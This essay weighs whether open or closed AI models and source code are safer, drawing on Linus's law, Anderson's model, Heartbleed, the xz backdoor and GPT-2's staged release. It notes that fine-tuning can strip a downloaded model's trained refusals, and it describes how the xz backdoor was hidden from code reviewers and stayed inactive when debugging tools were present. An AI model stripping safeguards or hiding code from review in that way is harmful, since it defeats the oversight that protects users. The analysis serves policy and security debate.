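# Open and closed AI models and source code: does secrecy make them safer?

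## What can be opened or closed, and the four arguments

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many uses, from chatbots to programming tools. Developers disagree about how much of a model to release to the public. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of GPT, keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access to them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its Kimi models. Safety is one of the main reasons developers give for keeping a model closed. Critics reply that hardly anybody can check a closed model. Programmers had a similar dispute over ordinary software long before foundation models existed, and both sides still borrow arguments from it.

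### What a model consists of

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts the contents of a model into datasets, code and weights. The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. Kimi K3, the largest downloadable model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. To produce them, a developer gathers and cleans training data, then runs training code that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. The developer then trains the model on smaller datasets, such as example answers to imitate and pairs of answers that people have ranked. Inference code loads the resulting weights and computes replies to users. Anyone with the weights and the inference code can run the model without asking the developer, and can change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on data they choose.

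A chatbot combines a model with an interface, a set of standing instructions, and usually some filters and logs. Safeguards (the measures that limit harmful use) can be part of the model or part of the service around it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusal is then part of the weights. A filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a team that closes abusive accounts, belongs to the service. Basdevant and colleagues therefore treat safety measures as an attribute of the whole system and not of the model. Somebody who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove, but does not get the developer's filters and account checks.

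A developer can publish any of these parts and withhold the others. Meta released the weights and inference code of its Llama models under a restrictive licence but kept the training code. The BigScience project published the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM, but restricted how people may use them. Ordinary software is simpler, because programmers read its source code to understand the program and edit the same code to change it. A model has no obvious equivalent, and Basdevant and colleagues leave open whether it would be the dataset or the weights.

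### Degrees of openness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, lists seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Four of them are enough to follow most of the dispute. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is an example of a fully closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model releases, lists it as unreleased.

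| Degree | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The public has no way to use the model | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) |
| Paid service | Customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Open-source AI | Anyone can also study how the developer made the model, and rebuild something close to it | Olmo (Ai2) |

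Access to a model can also be partly open. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, so customers can change the model's behaviour without having the weights. This is a form of structured access, in which people use or study a model under set conditions while the developer keeps the weights.

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may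 withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but it still has to describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer filtered it.

Open weights alone fall well short of this. A person with the weights can watch what the model does but often cannot find out why. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers working with Olmo added new information to its training data and observed when the model memorised and forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the saved intermediate versions of the model, which the finished weights could not replace. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the definition requires.

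The distance in ability between closed and open models is now short. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood where a publicly available closed model had stood 93 days earlier, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, while the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. In cyberattack skills the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two other recent open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

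### The control argument

The argument for closure is about what a developer can still do after launch.

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and run it unobserved.
2. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor use, repair a fault for every user at once, and cut off people who abuse the service.
3. Nobody can recall weights once the public has them.
4. So a model capable of serious harm is safer closed.

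*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Most people who accept the premises draw a milder conclusion. When some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive denied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had ever sought one. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but worried that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to those with dangerous capabilities or to "monitor their usage", as quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

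Some people with reason to dispute the premises also accept them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written partly by staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. It acknowledges that a developer can no longer monitor a model once it is released, that malicious users can fine-tune away its safeguards, and that one such user can pass the altered copy to many others.

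The control argument would be weaker if serious misuse happened through closed services about as often as through open models of similar ability, because monitoring and account bans would then be preventing very little. Theft of model weights would also weaken it, since a developer cannot control a copy in someone else's hands, though no confirmed public case was known up to December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

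### The scrutiny argument

Defenders of open-source software were making this argument decades ago, and Meta made a version of it for Llama 2 in 2023.

1. Developers miss some of the faults in what they build.
2. When more independent people can examine a system in full, they find and report more of those faults.
3. Somebody then repairs the faults before attackers can make much use of them.
4. So an open system ends up safer than a closed one.

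Outsiders can study a model better when they have full access to it. Tse and colleagues note that some interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is impossible for someone who can only send requests to a service. Outside testers who simulate attacks also get more realistic results when they can use the tools a real attacker would have.

The premise that flaws can be repaired transfers least easily from software to AI models. A company that hosts a model can fix it for everybody in an afternoon, whereas the publisher of open weights can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Attackers can also study the published model. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI follow human intentions, draws on earlier work on disclosure to argue that openness helps to the extent that attackers probably already knew the secret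 and the authorities can use the public information to make repairs. *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026) reports that Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

A serious fault that went unnoticed for years in something public and widely used, despite its many possible readers, would count against this argument. A pattern of attackers finding such faults first would be even stronger evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the cautious claim that a wider pool of testers makes discovery more likely but does not guarantee it.

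### The knowledge-imbalance objection

Critics of closed models generalise from cases like that of Google's Gemini, which at one point produced outputs that reinforced harmful stereotypes. According to *The Open Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), it remained unclear whether the cause was biased training data, a badly chosen training objective or something else, because developers of closed models often withhold the information needed to find out.

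1. The evidence about a closed model's safety, such as its training data, internal test results and records of abuse, lies with the developer and a few reviewers of the developer's choosing.
2. The developer earns money from the model and has a reason to show it in a good light.
3. A safety claim that no independent person can check is a poor basis for trust.
4. So regulators, researchers and users cannot tell whether a closed model is as safe as its developer claims.

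This conclusion concerns only what people can know. A closed model might be perfectly safe even if nobody outside the company could verify it. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, industry watchers have observed that secrecy arrived at about the time models became economically useful. The timing does not settle much about companies' motives for secrecy, since a model useful enough to sell may also be useful enough to abuse.

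The objection would be much weaker if outsiders with structured access regularly chose their own tests, published unwelcome results without needing the developer's consent, and turned out to be right. That would correct the imbalance without releasing the weights.

Supporters of closed models see an advantage in having a small number of professionals examine them, because the developer has vetted these reviewers, they are competent, and they will not post instructions for making a weapon on the internet. Critics see the same arrangement as a defect, because the reviewers are few, the company under review picked them, and they may be unable to publish what they find. Both descriptions can be accurate. Readers therefore can't judge a model's safety from the statement that "experts have examined" it unless they also know who selected the experts, what the experts could see, and whether they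 were free to report it.

### The separability argument

A fourth group thinks the other three are arguing over the wrong variable.

1. The harm a model can do depends on its capability, its safeguards, the people who use it and the setting in which they use it.
2. Openness alters some of these but settles none of them. A weak model is harmless with its weights public, and a strong one can do damage from behind a paid service.
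3. Developers and regulators can act on capability, safeguards and use directly, by testing models and setting rules.
4. So policy should aim at the risk and treat openness as one factor in it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes this view, arguing that policymakers should single out advanced open-weight models because the danger comes mainly from capability. Amodei's call for mandatory safety testing of all models before release, open or closed, also fits this view. A related idea is marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

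*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly supports the separability argument. It says that some models might pose major risks however they are released, but that others might enable acute misuse if their weights were public, even with safeguards. For those models, the form of release matters. Tse and colleagues respond that open-weight developers should leave a wider margin of safety by acting on warning signs at a lower level of capability than closed developers, because most of the protections available to a service disappear once a model is downloaded. If no safeguard survives the download, the separability argument fails for capable models, because openness would then determine their risk.

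### Three kinds of risk

People who trade these arguments often have different harms in mind, and openness does not affect all of them in the same way.

The control argument applies most naturally to misuse by others. With open weights, a fraudster or weapons-maker can use a model that no one is monitoring, and can produce text and images without the hidden marks some services add to identify AI output. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the concern with frontier models is mostly misuse by well-resourced groups.

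Faults in the model itself can do harm that nobody intends. A model may be biased, give bad medical advice or act against its user's instructions. Publishing the weights lets more people look for these faults, but it also spreads them into every product built on the model. A business that fine-tunes its copy on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights increase the risk of people losing control of an AI system altogether, and left it out of their list of added risks. An open-weight developer contributed to their framework, which is a reason to want someone else to confirm the finding.

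Another risk is concentration of power, where a model does exactly what its owner wants and the owner's aims are harmful. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that a closed, obedient and highly capable system would serve the goals of whoever controlled it, while open models would let companies, governments and the public keep one another in check. Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build the strongest models and use them for military superiority or repression, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. Publishing a model is also an exercise of power. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher quoted in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), observed that on release "a single actor or company makes a major AI governance decision" on behalf of everyone else.

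## Whether public source code was better checked, from Linus's law to the xz backdoor

People who apply the scrutiny argument to AI usually borrow from an 1883 rule for designing ciphers and a programmers' slogan from the 1990s. Advocates quote the two together so often that they seem like one idea, but only the slogan is about how many people examine the code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists, in English, the six requirements that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for a military cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it causes no trouble if an enemy steals it. Another is that users can easily remember and change their keys. A key is a short secret, such as a number, that two people use with a cipher others may also be using. The designer should assume that the enemy has the machine and make sure it is useless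 without the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system".

*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage from one leak, but they can't easily vary the design. Mathematicians can also calculate how much effort it would take to guess a random key, but nobody can calculate how long a clever opponent will need to guess a design.

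Kerckhoffs did not tell anyone to publish their designs, and a cipher can satisfy his principle while its design stays secret. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, sees nothing wrong with hiding a design that would be strong anyway, since secrecy gives attackers one more obstacle. British codebreakers lost time on the German Enigma machine because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. The principle also has no bearing on how many people will examine a public design.

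So the principle is a good reason to distrust a developer whose system is safe only if nobody finds out how it works. (By the same standard, model weights would make a poor key, because a developer can't cheaply replace them after a theft.) But the principle is no reason to think that publishing a system is enough to make it safer, because somebody also has to read it.

### Linus's law

The claim that people do read public source code comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain Linux, an operating system that thousands of part-time volunteers were writing over the internet. He had believed that important software needed a small group working in seclusion, with long gaps between releases. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, did the opposite and sometimes released a new version more than once a day. It worked, and Raymond explained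 why with what he named Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The longer version requires a large enough base of testers and co-developers. Each user runs the program a little differently and brings different tools to it, so every extra user raises the chance that a given bug is easy for somebody. Adding more bug hunters doesn't slow the work, because they need to talk to a coordinator but hardly need to talk to each other. Torvalds corrected Raymond on one point, telling him that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

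Raymond's evidence was Linux and his own email program, fetchmail, which he developed in the same way to test the idea. He argued that if the law were false, something as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs.

That is a fair test for the kind of bug that makes a system collapse. An ordinary bug crashes the program or loses someone's email, which gives the victim reason to complain, but a security flaw may cause no trouble for years, until an attacker uses it. Most of Raymond's "eyeballs" are people who notice trouble while doing something else, so they are little help in finding such a flaw, which takes someone who is looking for it. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes this objection from Elias Levy, who moderated a mailing list on security flaws: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

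### Anderson's model

Attackers can read public code too. In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The proof uses a model of how software gets more reliable with testing. A large program starts out with many flaws, some easy to trigger and some very rare. Suppose a particular flaw surfaces E times an hour on average. The chance that testers still haven't hit it after t hours of random testing is e^(−Et), which shrinks quickly for common flaws and slowly for rare ones. Half an hour of testing will probably turn up a flaw that surfaces every ten minutes. A million hours will turn up most of the flaws that surface at least once in a million hours, and the rarer ones stay in. Anderson and two colleagues had shown that when all the surviving flaws are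 added up, the program's failure rate after t hours of testing is about

K / t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with (lower is better). This is slow progress. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

Now close the source code, so that people have to hunt for flaws by trying inputs and watching what happens. Say each flaw becomes λ times harder to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ, which by itself would cut the failure rate to K/(λt). But the testers slow down too, and their t hours of work are now worth only t/λ. Put t/λ in place of t and the λs cancel:

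K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

In a later version of the proof, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* cites values of λ from 3 to 5 for mature systems. With λ = 5, K = 1 and t = 1,000 hours, an attacker finds a way into open code about once every 1,000 hours. If the code is closed to everybody, including the testers, their 1,000 hours are only as effective as 200 hours of testing open code. An attacker who could read the code would then break in about once every 200 hours, but one who can't read it takes five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.

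A company's own testers can read the source code even when the program is closed. If they spend 1,000 hours reading it and attackers can't read it at all, the factor of five slows only the attackers, and the closed program is safer. But publishing the code may attract outside testers who would never have worked on a closed program. If they bring the total to 10,000 hours, the open program is safer.

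| Who can read the code | Testing, counted in hours of reading | Attacker's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Nobody, testers included | 200 | 5 × 200 = 1,000 hours |
| In-house testers only | 1,000 | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 hours |
| Everyone, and outsiders add 9,000 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |

The table implies that if a company tests its own code properly, publishing the code makes the program safer only when it multiplies the useful testing by more than λ. With λ between 3 and 5, a few curious readers would not be enough, but a few times the company's own effort would be.

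Anderson points out that the company's head start also fades once the public starts using the program. If outsiders test the finished product for another 100,000 hours in the open case, every tester has read the code, so all 101,000 hours count in full and the attacker waits that long. With the same testing in the closed case, the outsiders' work counts for 20,000 hours and the company's for 1,000, and the attacker waits five times the total, or 105,000 hours. The closed version is still ahead, by 4 per cent.

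### Where the model stops being fair

The cancellation holds only if there are many independent flaws, people find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson never believed the real world met these conditions. He wanted the theorem to make people argue about how reality departs from them, and he listed many ways it does.

Rare flaws favour attackers over defenders regardless of who can read the code. Anderson showed this with an imaginary program that has a million flaws, each of which surfaces once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, so the chance that the defender has already removed the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. Open and closed code are also no longer equally secure in this case. Testing removes so few flaws that slowing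 the testers makes almost no difference, while slowing the attacker by a factor of five still turns 1,000 hours into 5,000. In the model, closed code is therefore safer for a system whose supply of flaws is practically endless.

Other departures favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their code, which lowers K. Hostile testers also find more flaws. In Anderson's experience, the evaluators a vendor pays are often nowhere near as good as the competitors and glory-seeking students who attack a product after release, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a small panel of chosen reviewers.

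As a rough real-world check, Anderson compared Windows and Linux. Each was getting about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. More users should mean more testing and a more reliable product, so he guessed that Linux had made up for having fewer users through better code and more effective bug reporting. Two figures are weak evidence for that, particularly because he also thought people were more hostile to Windows, and because the counts omit unreported flaws.

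### When disclosure helps the defenders

The law professor Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, asked how programmers' situation differs from soldiers'. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships," and both groups seem to know their own business.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) starts with the example of a pit in a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but badly against the second if the first survived, shouted or posted its location online. Hiding a defence therefore helps most when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned. Mass-market software meets none of these conditions. A hacker can buy or copy the program, try attacks repeatedly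 and safely at home, and share whatever works. Swire compares this with video games, whose players post the secrets online almost as soon as a game comes out.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain for mass-market software because the defenders need to know about its flaws. If Microsoft wanted to tell only trustworthy people about a hole in Outlook, it would have to tell thousands or perhaps millions of them, and attackers would soon hear of it.

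Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, classifies cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little. In the open-source case, the reverse is true. When disclosure helps both a lot, people have to choose carefully whom they share the information with, and when it helps neither much, the information might as well be public. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many independent users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to make them install a fix. Unlike an army, the owners of the world's web servers have no such chain of command.

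Princeton CITP replied that the two camps are closer than Swire claimed. Cryptographers also keep secrets, but they can choose ones that are easy to replace, while a navy can't encrypt a troopship and has to hide its route. I think Swire's own qualification is more useful. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, can work without being discovered, so surveillance can stay secret through any number of attacks. He concluded that improved security alone would probably not justify publishing how a surveillance system works, which is a point in favour of the abuse monitoring that closed AI services run.

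### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free, public library of code that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic. A feature called the heartbeat, added in March 2012, lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Sometimes that included passwords or the server's private keys.

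The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL's public source code for about two years. One of the project's developers had reviewed the faulty lines before they were added and missed the mistake. A Google researcher and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, later found it independently, and the project announced it in April 2014. By then it affected hundreds of thousands of web servers.

This is a clear counterexample to the slogan. The code was public, security-critical and used nearly everywhere, and the bug was not especially deep, but too few people were reading the code. OpenSSL had a handful of developers, hardly any of them full-time, and companies that depended on it mostly assumed that someone else was checking it. Anderson had written more than a decade earlier that the assurance of a component depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, not on "what it might get in theory".

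The Google researcher found the bug by auditing the source code line by line. Codenomicon found it while working on a tool that tests software by sending it awkward messages, a method that also works on closed programs. So only the first discovery depended on the source code being open. Afterwards many site owners replaced the keys that might have leaked, which was the remedy Kerckhoffs had wanted to keep easy.

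Heartbleed does not show that closed code is safer, because we don't know how long comparable flaws survive in closed programs. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can repair it without telling anybody. But Heartbleed was not an isolated case of a flaw surviving for years in public code. Schryen cites a study by Ozment and Schechter of OpenBSD, a public operating system whose developers emphasize security. Half of the foundational flaws, meaning those already in the code when the study period began, had survived for at least 2.6 years.

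### The xz backdoor

Ten years later, someone deliberately put a security hole in the public code of xz, a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. One volunteer had maintained xz almost alone until a contributor calling himself Jia Tan spent a couple of years doing helpful work on it and earned the right to publish releases. The releases of late February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in.

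The xz backdoor targeted SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH doesn't use xz itself, but several Linux distributions modify SSH to load another component, which loads part of xz. The malicious code used this connection to take over a step in checking a user's key. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought this would probably let an attacker log in or run commands without permission.

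Andres Freund, a software engineer and by his own account not a security researcher, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins, not while reading xz's code. He noticed that logins on a test version of the Debian distribution were using too much processor time, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds where it had taken 0.3. A tool for catching memory errors was also reporting errors. He traced the delay to xz and first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then found the tampering in the project's own files. He disclosed it publicly on 29 March. By then, few distributions had adopted the compromised versions, and most of those had included them only in pre-releases.

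Both sides cite this case. Its second half, the investigation, is good evidence for the scrutiny argument. Freund could trace half a second of delay through three layers of other people's software because all of it was open to him, and he could look up who had changed which file and when. Colleagues joined in at once. One isolated the injected code, another wrote a script to detect infected machines, and Freund's announcement included both. This is very nearly the division of labour that Torvalds described, in which one person finds the problem and others understand it. A customer of a closed product could have noticed the same delay, but would have had to report it to the vendor and hope the vendor investigated.

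The first half of the story weakens the case for openness, because no reader caught the backdoor in advance. The attacker had hidden most of it in compressed files disguised as test data. The line that activated it was missing from the public repository, where programmers discuss and inspect changes, and appeared only in the packaged releases that distributions download. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that someone who looked at the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The code was also designed to detect debugging tools and stay inactive around them. Freund might have had no reason to look if the code had run half a second faster, and nobody can know how many more carefully made backdoors have gone unnoticed.

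Publishing code is different from accepting it from strangers, and some people confuse the two when they blame openness for letting Jia Tan in. A company can publish all its code and still write it in-house. Keeping the code secret also wouldn't stop a company from hiring someone who would plant a backdoor.

### Comparisons across many programs

Two famous cases can't show which kind of software is safer on average, and for a long time the systematic evidence was poor because most studies looked at only one program or a few. Schryen and Rich (2010) compared published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used packages, some open and some closed, including operating systems, databases, browsers, email clients and office software. They found that whether a package was open or closed did not determine how severe its flaws were or how its developers patched them. Severity varied with the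 type of application, and patching varied with the policy of the particular group behind the software.

This is roughly what Anderson's theorem predicts, but it doesn't prove the theorem. Seventeen packages is a small sample once divided by type, and the comparison includes only vulnerabilities that somebody chose to publish. Anderson's team had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about bugs until television coverage forced them to respond. The comparison would make closed code look better relative to open code than it is if closed developers hide more of their flaws, or if outsiders can find more flaws in open code because it is easier to read. Nobody knows how large either effect is. Anderson suggested a better experiment, following a program that splits into an open and a closed version to see which improves faster.

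I still put some weight on the result. If public code were far better checked, or far easier to attack, a study of 17 major products should have shown some sign of it. The study found that who runs a project matters more than whether the public can see the code.

### Who reads public code, and who repairs it

Reading other people's code is dull, and volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. Anderson's example was the part of Linux that handles smartcards, which was unlikely to get as much attention from volunteers as a hostile government could afford to give it. One answer is that a big enough community will contain somebody who enjoys even smartcard drivers. Perhaps, but OpenSSL was far more important than a smartcard driver and still went short. The economist Hal Varian, whose analysis Anderson summarises, showed why popularity doesn't fix this. When security depends on everybody's combined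 effort, each participant does too little, because the others' work protects them anyway. Public code therefore gets a serious reading mainly when someone has a reason of their own to do it: a salary, a bounty, a reputation to make, or a product that would fail without it. (AI tools that find vulnerabilities make the reading much cheaper, for attackers as well.)

Reviewers also need to read the same code that people install. The line that activated the xz backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so reading the repository could not have revealed it. Distributions can avoid this problem by building programs from the public repository themselves, or by checking that the packaged release matches it.

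Someone must then act on what readers find, and no kind of project guarantees this. A study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing internally over which department was to blame. Paid staff are easier to direct than volunteers, but they may treat bug reports as extra work. Published source code has the advantage that outsiders can write a fix as well as report the bug.

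Finally, the repair has to reach the people who use the program. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. They worked because many customers had put off installing the patches, often quite rationally, for fear that an update would break something. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that if a program has so many unrelated flaws that fixing one hardly makes it harder to attack, announcing that flaw may do net harm, since anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch becomes an easy target. Whether public scrutiny improves security thus depends a good deal on how fast users update. Software has a working system of patches, and disclosing its flaws often favours the defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) accepts this but argues that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

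## GPT-2 in 2019 and the argument that models differ from software

When OpenAI held back a language model on safety grounds in February 2019, it called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where it means telling a software maker about a flaw before the public, so the maker has time to write a patch. OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. But it wasn't obvious what a patch for a language model would be, and over the next few years several researchers tried to work out how much of the software debate applied to models.

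### Nine months of staged release

GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages, generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for several coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), getting a good sample took a few tries, and about half the attempts were reasonable on popular topics such as Brexit.

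The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million, a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abuse. Zhang (2019) wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that no AI lab had refused to publish its work in the name of safety before.

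OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while people discussed the implications. It then published larger versions one at a time. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found text from the three largest.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
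| February | 124 million weights | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI began sharing the unpublished versions with selected partners in May and had four partners by August. Besides the Cornell group, a team at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's text. For everyone else, OpenAI published large samples of output from all four versions of the model.

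Some of the results were worrying. In one Cornell experiment, 72 per cent of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But in the Cornell scores, the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the full model.

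OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still flag more human-written posts than machine-written ones. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, which in this example would cut the false positives to ten or fewer.

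In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual instances, and it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because OpenAI had no way to monitor the copies people had downloaded, and few people had the full version for most of the period. The report also doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse.

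### Two students and $50,000

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some other developers, including Hugging Face, had adopted staged releases of their own. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy online, with 1.5 billion weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how the pair trained it without having worked on language models before.

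The students who replicated GPT-2 adapted the code of Grover, a model that another team had built to generate and detect fake news. OpenAI had not released its dataset but had explained that it collected web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted up, so the students collected a similar set. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied the computing power. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets.

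Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that if two beginners could do this, so could plenty of malicious people, and that holding back the weights therefore gave little protection. They also thought that publishing such models would help defenders, because the models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text. Their dataset still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

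Withholding GPT-2's weights gained OpenAI only about six months, because the method was public and anyone with enough money could repeat the training. The training also became cheaper over time. In a post quoted by Willison, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimated in January 2026 that the cost had fallen by a factor of 600 in seven years. A delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare, but a developer has to guess when the danger will arrive. In an essay excerpted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI during the release and later moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

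### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers objected that they could not check the danger OpenAI was publicly warning about. VentureBeat reported that the wider community could not fully verify or replicate the results. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a post reproduced by The Next Web that journalists had seen results from the large model in advance, but no researcher he knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said the policy had put academics "at a big disadvantage", according to The Lowdown Blog (2019).

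Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the case at greater length in his open letter. He pointed out that OpenAI had hand-picked its showpiece, a news story about unicorns, yet the story gave the animals a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. OpenAI also hadn't compared GPT-2 with fine-tuned rival models, so outsiders couldn't tell how far ahead it was. Zhang trusted OpenAI's results because of its earlier open work, but warned that other labs would lie if nobody could check them.

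Zhang also argued that secrecy was the wrong remedy for this type of danger. Governments have to restrict uranium because knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but Photoshop did little damage, in his view, because people knew that photographs could be faked. He expected synthetic text to do little damage too once the public was familiar with it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a published reply, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

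OpenAI answered the complaint about checking partly by conceding in its announcement that it was unsure the decision was right. Clark said one purpose of the decision was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. The partnerships were a more substantial answer because they let outsiders test the full model, but they began three months after the announcement, and OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, because auditors may otherwise fear losing their access if they share unflattering results.

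The critics were right that OpenAI's claim needed independent checking, but that didn't require giving everyone the weights. Promptly giving access to researchers whom OpenAI hadn't chosen would have addressed most of their complaint, and Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

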